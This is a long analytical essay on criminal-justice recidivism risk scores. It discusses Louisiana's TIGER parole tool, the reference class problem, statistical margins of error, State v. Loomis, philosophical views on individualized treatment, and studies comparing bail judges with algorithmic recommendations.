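Paralysis is the closest parallel to a hip cast. A doctor can confirm it, and a man who cannot move his arms or legs cannot break into a house. He can still commit fraud, threaten a witness or arrange a drug sale by phone, so the exception covers only some of the offences a tool predicts. Doctors can usually confirm a terminal illness too, but a man with a year to live may be fit for most of that year. The exception is sound once the illness has disabled him or he has very little time left.

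A new job, recent sobriety and a supportive family are ordinary predictors, common enough for developers to record. Some tools already include related facts. The LS/CMI, for example, has items on alcohol and drug problems. A judge can phone an employer or order a drug test, but neither will show whether the job or the sobriety will last.

Parole board members can disagree about the effect of family support. ProPublica reported in January 2026 on Ray Soileau, a Louisiana prisoner serving 14 years for punching his mother in the eye and fighting the police who came to arrest him. His mother, who has one leg and several illnesses, asked the parole board to release him because she needed his help. Four of the five board members voted to release him, but the fifth considered him a danger to his family, and her vote was enough to keep him in prison.

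Remorse fails all three conditions. Many defendants express it, and a court cannot verify it. In the Quebec study, similar judgments by staff did not significantly improve the prediction of reoffending. Remorse may affect how much punishment a judge thinks someone deserves, but that is no reason to think the score is wrong.

A specific threat would raise a defendant's risk rather than lower it. Suppose a man with a low score has messaged his former partner that he will kill her when he gets out. The court can check the message, but people do not always carry out their threats, so the threat's effect on his risk is much less certain than that of a hip cast. The judge may still have good reason to act on it, because such grave possible harm can justify accepting less risk. That reason could apply even if the score were accurate. A tool for domestic violence cases could also include threats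 as an ordinary predictor.

### Calvin Alexander and Louisiana's TIGER score

In Louisiana, a risk score can bar a prisoner from parole, and the parole board cannot make an exception. ProPublica and Verite News, a New Orleans news organization, reported in April 2025 on the case of Calvin Alexander, who was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. He had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. His daughter had made up a room for him in her home. Two months before his parole hearing, due in September 2024, prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible. The state's tool, TIGER, had scored him as moderate risk, and a new law restricted parole to people rated low risk.

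The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told reporters it was meant to direct counselling, therapy and job training to the prisoners most likely to reoffend. Officials began to use it in parole decisions in 2018. A low score could help a prisoner. LSU gives the example of Theortric Givens, who left Angola prison after 44 years partly because TIGER rated him low-risk.

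ProPublica lists the score's inputs as the prisoner's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Parole violations have a large effect on the score. Alexander had violated his parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew, and this still counted against him three decades later. None of these inputs covers health or efforts to reform, so his blindness, his wheelchair and his classes could not lower his score. Officials told him that nothing he did would change it.

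The score is one of several measures of eligibility for parole, though ProPublica describes it as the "sole measure". The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, the statute that governs the parole board, allows parole only if the panel votes unanimously and the prisoner meets five conditions. These are a low-risk rating, three years without a major disciplinary offence, 100 hours of pre-release classes where the prison offers them, any drug treatment the prisoner needs, and at least one course or qualification from a short list. The statute also directs the board to consider reports of medical examinations, but a good medical reason does not waive any of the five conditions.

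The board used to have more freedom. The earlier wording in the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which changed the rule, indicates that a low-risk rating was previously required only for parole by a majority vote. A unanimous panel could release someone with a higher score, and in 2021 one paroled Alonzo Allen, who had the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar criminal history. At the hearing, a warden praised his efforts to overcome addiction, and a board member asked him whether the tool might be wrong. In nearly four years, Allen had not violated the terms of his parole.

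Allen's success does not show that the board saw something the score left out. Many people at moderate risk never reoffend, so a panel that released them at random would also have successes. The evidence in his favor, such as progress with addiction and a record of taking classes, was also ordinary, and a tool could include it.

The case for an exception is stronger for Alexander, though he does not meet the conditions as clearly as Professor X. Anyone could verify that he was nearly blind and used a wheelchair, which made him very unlikely to commit a burglary or a street robbery. But his convictions were for drugs, and his disabilities would not prevent him from possessing or selling them. An exception would be sound if the board were worried about violence, but less so if it were worried about any new arrest. Unlike his disabilities, his current age is something a tool can easily include,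 as the PSA does, though ProPublica lists only age at first arrest among TIGER's inputs.

Because the board could not make an exception, any remedy had to come from elsewhere. The legislature could change the law. The secretary of the corrections department, who approves the risk assessment instrument, might choose one that takes health into account. Louisiana also has medical parole, a separate process that begins with prison medical staff. FAMM (2025), a group that campaigns for sentencing reform, found no information from the department suggesting that prisoners or their relatives can apply for it.

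A ban on exceptions eliminates false alarms but misses every true exception. In the worked example, the ban is better than the judge's discretion only if her false-alarm rate is above about 6%. About 13,000 Louisiana prisoners, nearly half the total, had a moderate or high rating in 2025, although not all were otherwise eligible for parole. If one in fifty of the 13,000 had a fact as decisive as the one in the example, the ban would cover about 260 true exceptions.

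The corrections department declined ProPublica's interview requests and did not answer its questions about TIGER. Governor Jeff Landry's administration did not respond to questions about racial bias in the scores. Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, had told a committee that unrealistic applications were delaying the most deserving prisoners, although the board's caseload had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. Board policy barred members from commenting on TIGER. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said in a statement that the governor's reforms would "enhance public safety". Legal scholars told ProPublica that the new rule might be unconstitutional because it may increase the severity of sentences already imposed.

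Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings, including Alexander's, because of risk scores. In the two years before Landry took office, it held 1,785 hearings and paroled 858 people. In his first two years, it held 714 and paroled 185. About three-quarters of the drop in paroles comes from holding fewer hearings and the rest from approving a smaller share. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, told ProPublica that the 2024 laws were only one cause of the drop. Reforms in 2017 had made more people eligible for parole, he said, and after the board released many of them, a larger share of the remaining prisoners had committed violent or sexual offences.

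Landry has argued that people the state releases early repeatedly return to crime. In response, ProPublica cites the state's own figures, which show that 22.2% of people released on parole reoffended within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full sentences. The comparison does not show that parole prevents crime, because the board paroled the people it thought safest.

A separate law ended parole, with some exceptions, for crimes committed from August 2024 onwards, so the low-risk rule applies mainly to people who were already in prison (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)*, 2024). *Advancing Reentry* (2026), a review by Parole Project, a Louisiana group that helps people leaving prison, describes no broad change of direction in the legislature's 2026 session. When ProPublica reported on Alexander in 2025, he had about five years left to serve, and his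 family feared he would not live to finish them.

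## Whether a group statistic can be evidence about one person

Louisiana rated Calvin Alexander as moderate risk by applying a formula to his record, and developers fit such formulas to what other people did. This is the starting point of a common objection to recidivism scores:

1. A recidivism score gives the rate of reoffending in a group.
2. A group's rate is not evidence about any one member.
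3. A court must base a sentence on evidence about the person it is sentencing.
4. Therefore a court may not base a sentence on a recidivism score.

A risk score gives a group's reoffending rate, and that rate is evidence about the group's members. Suppose a judge has to guess which of two defendants will reoffend. One belongs to a group in which 60% of people do, the other to a group in which 10% do, and she knows nothing else that separates them. In 100 such pairs, about 58 will contain exactly one reoffender, and in about 54 of those 58 he will come from the higher-rate group. If group rates had no bearing on individuals, choosing the defendant from that group would be right in only about half of the 58 pairs.

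People with the same score can differ in risk, so a group's rate does not determine the risk of each member. People who raise the objection may mean only this, but the rate can be evidence about a member's risk without settling it.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) explains when someone may use a group's rate as her estimate for one member. The members do not have to be alike, but she must have no reason to distinguish him from the others, so that swapping him with another member would not change her expectations. Suppose 20% of students fail an exam. A teacher who knows nothing about Karl can give him a 20% chance of failing, even though she knows that some students are much abler than others. Once she learns that Karl is very bright, 20% is no longer the right estimate. In the same way, a recidivism score is evidence about a defendant until the judge learns something relevant that the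 score leaves out.

### One defendant in three groups

A defendant belongs to many groups at once, and these groups have different rates of reoffending. For example, a defendant might be 23, have a burglary conviction and have completed drug treatment. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which group to use the reference class problem.

| Group | People | Reoffended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
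| Aged under 25 | 800 | 440 | 55% |
| Convicted of burglary | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Completed drug treatment | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| All three | 8 | 3 | 38% |

All four rates are correct and the defendant belongs to all four groups, so a prosecutor can quote 55% and a defence lawyer 25%. Using only people who share all three of his features doesn't settle the matter, because there are just eight of them. One more reoffender would have raised their rate to 50%, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 69%. Adding more facts would shrink the group until it contained only the defendant, whose outcome nobody knows yet.

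The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist, but a person may belong to more than one such group. A court might have good figures for young burglars and for young people who completed treatment, but too few cases of young burglars who completed treatment to give reliable figures.

Risk assessment tools make up for the shortage of cases with an assumed rule for how facts combine. The PSA adds points, so it can score a combination that its developers rarely or never saw, but the score then depends partly on the assumption. On the PSA's new-arrest scale, for instance, a prior felony conviction adds one point at any age, whether or not it affects the risk of a 20-year-old man and a 60-year-old man equally.

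The choice of group has affected prison sentences. In *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001), Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson discuss Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught at a New York airport with heroin in his stomach. He had made seven earlier trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. The government estimated that total from the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. But Shonubi worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and figures for toll collectors would have suggested that he had smuggled almost nothing. Statistics alone could not show which group was right. A federal appeals court rejected the estimate.

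Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem arises on every major account of probability, including those that do not define it as a frequency. The probability of a single event always depends on what one takes as given. Dawid gives the example of Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk of failing from how often he fails other exams or from how often other students fail statistics. Each estimate is reasonable for someone who has only that information, but the two will usually differ. Using both would require some way to combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the exam.

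A defendant's risk is relative to a set of facts, so statistics can't give a court a single figure for it. A court can reasonably ask which facts a tool uses and why. But the judge's own estimate also depends on the facts she happens to consider, so that is no reason to prefer it to the tool's.

### The dispute over margins of error

In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that statistical tools are too imprecise to be useful in assessing one person. One of their examples was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* explains that such tools give each category a probability rather than a yes-or-no prediction. The VRAG's developers followed 618 offenders, of whom 192 committed further violence.

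In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people did so, or 35%. Hart and colleagues gave this group rate a 95% margin of error of 27% to 44%. For an individual in the category, they gave a margin of 3% to 91% and concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" at the individual level.

They calculated both margins with a standard formula, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, for the plausible range of a group's true rate:

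(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of people who reoffended, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% margin. With *p* at 35% and *n* at 116, the formula gives a range of 27% to 44%. To calculate the margin for one person, Hart and colleagues kept *p* at 35% and set *n* to 1.

That calculation describes a sample of one person, 35% of whom reoffended, which is impossible. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, call such inputs "fictitious" and the results meaningless. Setting *n* to 1 also doesn't turn a formula for a group's rate into one for an individual's risk, because all the data still come from other people.

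Hart and colleagues defended their method with a card game. A player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so he wins 75% of the time. Over 10,000 deals he can expect to win between 74% and 76%, but for a single deal the formula gives 12% to 99%. Dawid replied that on a single deal the player wins either 0% or 100% of the time. His chance of winning is known to be exactly 75%, and he is uncertain only about which card will come up.

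The same distinction applies to defendants. More data will reduce a court's uncertainty about the group's rate. If the VRAG's developers had followed 10,000 people in the fifth category and again found a rate of 35%, the margin would have been about 34% to 36%. But no amount of data about other people will remove the court's uncertainty about whether this defendant will reoffend.

Members of the group may also differ in risk in ways the data cannot show. Imrey and Dawid compare a population in which everyone has a 60% risk of reoffending with one in which 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. If researchers draw two people at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that only one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. Larger samples would not distinguish the populations either, as long as researchers see only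 one outcome per person and have no recorded feature by which to split the group.

A doctor can sometimes estimate a patient's own risk of another migraine by counting that patient's migraines over many weeks. A court cannot release a defendant 20 times under the same conditions to see how often he reoffends. Imrey and Dawid therefore distinguish "individual" risk, which belongs to one person, from "individualized" risk, which is the rate among people who share certain characteristics with that person. Tools, clinicians and judges all supply only the individualized kind, so anyone who insists on a precise figure for individual risk would have to give up risk assessment altogether.

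Hart and colleagues still had a point that group rates from small samples are imprecise. In 2013 Hart and Cooke fitted a model to data on 90 sexual offenders, only 16 of whom had a new investigation, charge or conviction, and the margins of error for the group rates were wide. A group rate can also be wrong for a new place or time, and researchers rarely check whether it is. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* reviewed 50 studies of tools for people leaving forensic hospitals, and 41 of them reported only the AUC, which would be the same even if a tool overstated everyone's risk.

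A court can face a hard decision even when it knows the exact rate. If it treats everyone in the VRAG's fifth category as a future violent offender, it will be wrong about nearly two-thirds of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the court does to them and what harm it hopes to prevent. Imrey and Dawid note that if someone had a 50% chance of attempting murder within a week, we would at least consider taking precautions, even though we could not predict the outcome.

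### When equally accurate tools give different answers

The practical counterpart of the reference class problem is that two tools can be equally accurate overall and still give the same defendant different scores, because they use different facts or combine them differently.

Suppose two tools each predict whether 100 defendants will reoffend, and each is right about 80 of them. If both tools make the same 20 mistakes, they give every defendant the same prediction. If they make entirely different mistakes, they disagree about 40 defendants, and one tool is wrong about each of them. Their accuracy alone doesn't show how often they disagree. In a 2020 paper, Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun call this kind of disagreement between similarly accurate models "predictive multiplicity", and they found it among models fitted to recidivism data.

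Imrey and Dawid acknowledge that tools may disagree about a person and that there may be no objective reason to prefer one. When tools disagree about a defendant, the choice of tool can matter as much as anything he did. If a county chose its tool for no better reason than price or habit, he can fairly complain that his score is partly arbitrary.

The tools can disagree and still be informative, since each is right about 80 defendants. Both scores can also be defensible. One tool may be well calibrated for people with the same criminal record and the other for people with the same employment history, just as Karl has two defensible risks of failing. Nor is the disagreement a reason to prefer judges, who also disagree with each other. In Harris County, two magistrates agreed about similar cases only about 55% of the time.

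A court that sees two risk scores for the same defendant cannot simply average them, even when they match, because the right combination depends on how much information the tools share. Suppose 40% of all defendants reoffend, and two tools each put a man's risk at 60%. If the tools use the same facts, his risk is still 60%, but if they use unrelated facts that each raise his odds independently, it is about 77%.

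### Judges also generalize

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer gives a broader reply to the objection, arguing that judgments that seem to concern only one person also rest on generalizations. A judge may expect a defendant to stay out of trouble because he has just become a father. Her prediction depends on her belief that new fathers tend to settle down, which may come from defendants she remembers or something she has read. New fathers are a reference class too, though she has probably never counted how many of them reoffended.

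A judge who reasons about causes also relies on generalizations. She might notice that a man has only ever stolen with his older brother, and that the brother has moved abroad. These facts are more specific than anything in the PSA, but a prediction based on them still depends on a general belief about what happens when people lose the companion they offend with. If that belief is false, her prediction is unfounded.

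Schauer's reply defeats the objection in its general form, because an argument that ruled out every group-based prediction would also rule out the judge's. But it does not show that the tool's predictions and the judge's are equally good. A tool applies a few generalizations that researchers have tested, while a judge can pick whichever of thousands of untested ones seems to fit the case.

### *State v. Loomis*

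The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the objection in 2016. Prosecutors in La Crosse County had charged Eric Loomis with five offences, alleging that he drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three on the understanding that the judge could still take them into account.

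The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis as high risk for pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violence. It also warned that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a "high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, the risk assessment, and Loomis's history, including his record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

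Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. He said that he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula, that a score drawn from group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that the court did not know which population COMPAS had compared him with. The trial judge replied that he had used the scores only to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

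The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighed the facts but could check whether they were correct. His report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests. She also held that including sex as a factor made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him. He had not argued that its use denied him equal protection, which is a separate constitutional claim.

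On individualized sentencing, Bradley accepted much of Loomis's argument about group data. Under the state's own guidance, a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never been violent. She wrote that Loomis would have had a stronger constitutional claim if such a score had decided the sentence. But a judge who considers the score along with other facts has more information to help fit the sentence to the person. She expected judges to use discretion when assessing each defendant's score, just as corrections staff should disregard scores that other facts contradict.

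The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when assessing whether someone can safely live under supervision in the community, and when setting the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether community supervision is safe. They must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment has to list these limits and give five cautions:

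- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs facts and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
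- Its developers designed it for corrections officials deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, and did not intend it for sentencing.

The caution about groups is right that a score cannot identify who will reoffend. But if a judge takes the caution to mean that the score has no bearing on the defendant, that reading contradicts the rest of the ruling, since the court would have had no reason to let her consider the score.

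The limits are also hard to reconcile with the permitted uses. When a judge decides that an offender cannot safely live in the community, she usually sends them to prison, so a score that helps with the first decision also helps with the second. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, who agreed with the result, tried to clarify the ruling by writing that courts may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. That distinction works in a case like Loomis's, where the judge said the score made no difference. It is harder to apply when a score leads a judge to divert someone from prison, a use the court expressly allowed, because the score then does affect the outcome.

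ProPublica's report on the ruling, republished by Urban Milwaukee as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, suggested that judges might find the required warnings hard to follow. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that judges should also explain on the record how relevant the tool is to the case and what its strengths and weaknesses are. She criticized her colleagues for refusing to let Northpointe file a brief about COMPAS. The court "needed all the help it could get," she wrote, because the lawyers at the hearing could answer few questions about how the tool worked.

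### Indiana's approach and later cases

Indiana's Supreme Court had already dealt with similar arguments. Anthony Malenchik, a 20-year-old with a long record, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The trial judge mentioned his high LSI-R score and gave him six years, with two suspended. In an earlier case, an Indiana appeals court had said that scoring models undercut a judge's duty to individualize sentences. In *Malenchik v. State*, Justice Dickson (2010) rejected that view and held that scores can help a judge tailor a sentence to an offender.

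Under this ruling, a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance, and a judge may not use it to determine the total length of a sentence. The judge may consider it when deciding how the offender serves the sentence, including whether to suspend part of it, what treatment to require and what probation conditions to set. The LSI-R's own manual, which the court quoted, says it was "never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

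Indiana and Wisconsin therefore draw a similar line, but Indiana is much more confident in the tools. Dickson found the LSI-R reliable enough for sentencing and encouraged judges to use it, and his ruling requires no written cautions.

It can be hard to tell from a judge's remarks whether the judge treated a score as evidence of risk or of a need for treatment. In one remark, Malenchik's judge mentioned a high risk of reoffending, then the LSI-R and the SASSI (a screening test for substance abuse), then the need to take certain steps. Because the court reporter left out the punctuation, the Supreme Court could not tell which of the two he meant the tests to show. It upheld the sentence because he had given plenty of other reasons.

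The rule also applies to low scores. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) reports an appeal decided on the same day as *Malenchik*. A man convicted of child molesting argued that the trial judge should have counted his relatively low LSI-R score in his favor, and the court applied *Malenchik* to him as well. Later judges have not kept scores entirely separate from sentence length. The Indiana Lawyer's *Divided appeals court reduces child molester's sentence* describes a 69-year-old man with dementia, a brain injury and no criminal record. Two of the appeal judges found his sentence inappropriate, noting his low risk score along with these facts.

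The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so it did not rule on his constitutional arguments. The same year, the Kansas Court of Appeals ruled in *State v. Walls* that a man on probation had a right to see his complete LSI-R assessment, because he could not otherwise challenge the information used to set his supervision conditions. That complaint is separate from the one about group data, since a defendant who accepts that group rates are evidence can still object to a court's use of facts he had no chance to dispute.

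### What it means to treat a defendant as an individual

Some philosophers think a defendant might have a right to be treated as an individual even if a score were perfectly calibrated and no judge could improve on it. They disagree about what a judge would have to do to respect that right.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *"We Are All Different"* (2011) that a judge must use all the relevant information reasonably available to her, whether or not it is statistical. On this view, a judge fails the defendant by looking only at the score or by ignoring a useful one. A serious objection is that race, or a father's criminal record, may be relevant too. A judge who used either to predict reoffending would satisfy the requirement, yet the defendant would seem to have a strong complaint. Using more information can also make a prediction worse if the judge weighs it badly.

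Benjamin Eidelson's *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) connects the right to be treated as an individual with autonomy. On his view, a judge must give reasonable weight to evidence of how the defendant has shaped his own life, and she must not treat him as incapable of choosing differently in future. This explains what seems wrong with Louisiana's treatment of Calvin Alexander, whose classes and clean disciplinary record could not affect his eligibility for parole. It is less clear that Eidelson's view counts against risk tools in general, since most of the PSA's factors record past choices.

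Eidelson faces a harder problem when evidence about a person's choices does not improve the forecast, as with the Quebec staff's judgments of men's motivation to change. If a judge gives such evidence no weight, Eidelson's requirement adds little to Lippert-Rasmussen's. If she gives it weight, she will release some people who are more dangerous than others she detains, and some of those she releases will harm others.

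Under Renée Jorgensen's account, a judge would sometimes have to use less information. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2022), she argues that the right to be treated as an individual protects a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. People should be able to anticipate which facts the authorities will use as predictors and choose to avoid them. She therefore considers it unfair to use unchosen characteristics or the effects of injustice as evidence of lawbreaking. COMPAS does badly by this standard because its formula is secret. The PSA's rules are public, but they include age, which nobody chooses.

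Age also shows how following this view can cause harm. A tool that ignored age would understate the risk of many young defendants and overstate the risk of many old ones, so some 70-year-olds would stay in prison because of a rule meant to be fair to 20-year-olds. Jorgensen also writes mainly about how the authorities identify lawbreakers. A convicted offender has already had a chance to avoid punishment, so her argument may have less force at sentencing.

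Other philosophers ask why courts are reluctant to hold someone liable on statistics alone. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson discusses a driver whom an unidentified taxi forces off the road. One company owns most of the taxis in town, but that seems a poor reason to make it pay. Thomson argues that the company's market share has no suitable causal connection to the accident. A witness's report of the taxi's color does have one, because the color helps to cause the report.

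David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offer a different explanation in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence for a claim is "sensitive" if we would not have believed the claim had it been false. Market shares are not sensitive evidence, because they would have been the same if the other company's taxi had caused the accident. They argue that sensitivity matters to the law mainly because of incentives. If courts punish people for belonging to a group with a high crime rate, the group's members gain less by obeying the law.

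On these views, a sentencing judge should prefer evidence connected to the defendant's own conduct, such as a specific threat, over his membership of a high-rate group. But the views concern past events, and a future crime cannot cause the evidence a judge sees today. A man who seems dangerous in court may look the same whether or not he will reoffend, so the judge's impression is no more sensitive than the score. A strict requirement of sensitivity would rule out both. The argument from incentives is more relevant to scores, because a man can avoid a new conviction but cannot change his date of birth. Even so, someone with an unfavorable score has a reason to obey the law, because he cannot be sentenced without a conviction.

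Lippert-Rasmussen's and Eidelson's accounts give a judge a reason to hear the defendant in person when he can tell her something relevant, though none of the accounts discussed here always requires it. The law goes further. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), which Loomis cited, the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had relied partly on information that the defendant had "no opportunity to deny or explain". A hearing lets a defendant correct the record, argue that the score compares him with the wrong people, and receive an answer, even if the forecast stays the same.

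The main objection to basing the right on a hearing is that the hearing may be an empty formality. Loomis could dispute his answers to the COMPAS questions but not how the tool weighted them, and a prisoner whom the law bars from parole has nothing to gain by speaking well. A hearing also exposes the judge to the defendant's manner and appearance, which may mislead her about his risk.

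## Whether bail judges detect differences the tool misses

The argument for judicial discretion also requires judges to detect differences in risk among people with the same score. Bail decisions are the best test of this because they are largely predictions, and records show what released defendants did before their cases ended. In the most detailed study, by Angelova and colleagues, about 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, but about 10% did better.

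### Why a fair comparison is difficult

A judge's own decisions determine which defendants have an outcome on record, because no one can observe what detained people would have done if released. Researchers call this gap in the data selective labels. Suppose a judge detains a man with a low score because his messages to a former partner alarm her. The court can't tell from its data whether she prevented an assault or jailed someone who would have caused no trouble.

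Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges may detain people partly because of unrecorded information, in which case detained and released defendants differ even if their records match. Researchers therefore can't simply assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. That would assume judges detect nothing beyond the record, which is what the researchers are trying to test.

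Almost any answer is possible because we don't know how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues tried two extreme assumptions on their own data: that none of the detained defendants would have broken the rules of release, and that all of them would have. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0% to 98%.

Judges may also have aims other than preventing reoffending. If a judge releases a risky defendant, she may have misjudged his risk, or she may have judged it accurately and released him because his children have nobody else to care for them. A researcher who looks only at reoffending will count both as mistakes. Economists call this the problem of omitted payoffs.

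Elections seem to give some judges another aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges more likely feared criticism than briefly changed their minds about who was dangerous.

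A recommendation can also affect decisions by offering a judge some protection from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a court where bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations changing what a judge risks by making a decision. For example, a judge may worry less about releasing someone if she can later say she followed official advice.

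### Comparing judge and tool at the same release rate

Suppose a court that follows a tool releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them reoffend. A judge also releases 80, but she detains ten whom the tool would release and releases ten whom it would detain. The ten she adds reoffend at a rate of 35%, while the ten they replace would have reoffended at a rate of 15%. On average, her changes add 3.5 reoffenders and remove 1.5, so the number of reoffenders rises from 16 to 18 and the rate from 20% to 22.5%.

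When a judge detains some people the tool would release and releases the same number it would detain, she reduces reoffending only if the people she releases reoffend less than the people she detains would have. If she detains ten people who would have reoffended at a rate of 30% and releases ten who reoffend at a rate of 35%, she increases reoffending.

The table compares her way of choosing whom to release with two others, assuming that each of the 20 people the tool would detain has a 35% risk.

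| Who chooses | Released | Reoffend, on average | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| The judge who swaps ten people | 80 | 18 | 22.5% |
| A lottery | 80 | 18.4 | 23% |
| A lenient judge who releases the tool's 80 and ten more | 90 | 19.5 | 21.7% |

The judge who swaps ten people does worse than the tool and barely better than choosing at random. The lenient judge also has a higher reoffending rate than the tool, but only because she accepts more risk to jail fewer people. The tool would have the same 21.7% rate if the court used it to release 90 people. Researchers therefore compare each judge with the tool at her own release rate, so that they don't mistake leniency for poor prediction.

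Selective labels are still a problem. Court records show the 35% rate, because the judge released those ten people, but not the 15% rate, because she detained the others. Angelova and colleagues estimated missing rates like this from the way cases were assigned to judges. About 60 judges worked in rotation at a court that was open day and night. Among people arrested at the same time and place, judges were assigned almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.

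Suppose a court followed the tool and released everyone with a score at or below some cutoff. If judges who release 80% of that group see misconduct among 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see 13%, extending a straight line through those two points gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% if the whole group is released. The estimate is most reliable when some judges already release nearly everyone in the group, because the line then extends only slightly beyond the data. Repeating this for many cutoffs gives the tool's expected misconduct rate at each release rate.

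This method allows judges to differ in how well they predict misconduct. Many earlier methods for studying randomly assigned judges assumed that all judges were equally good at it, which would have ruled out the differences in skill that the researchers wanted to measure.

### Results from one mid-Atlantic city

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest new-arrest score.

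Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of its working paper, reports that they overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release. Out of every 100 defendants, they therefore released eight or nine against the tool's advice and detained about ten against it, much like the judge in the example who swaps ten people.

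On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the tool at the same release rates. Misconduct means missing court or being rearrested before the case ended. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did worse than a lottery. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. In the abstract, they report the same 90% and 10% split and again describe most judges' overrides as no better than random. The more detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper.

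Out of every 1,000 defendants, 830 got out before trial, and about 132 of them (15.9%) missed court or were arrested. The researchers estimate that if judges had released all 1,000, 147 (14.7%) would have missed court or been arrested. The 170 detained defendants would therefore have added only 15, a rate of about 9%. On these figures, judges chose poorly, because the people in jail were safer on average than the people the judges let out. Releasing everyone would have lowered the rate of misconduct, although more people would have committed it.

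The 9% is a rough estimate because the 14.7% comes from extending a line, and its margin of error runs from about 13% to 17%. At the upper end, about 20% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and the judges would look somewhat better than a lottery.

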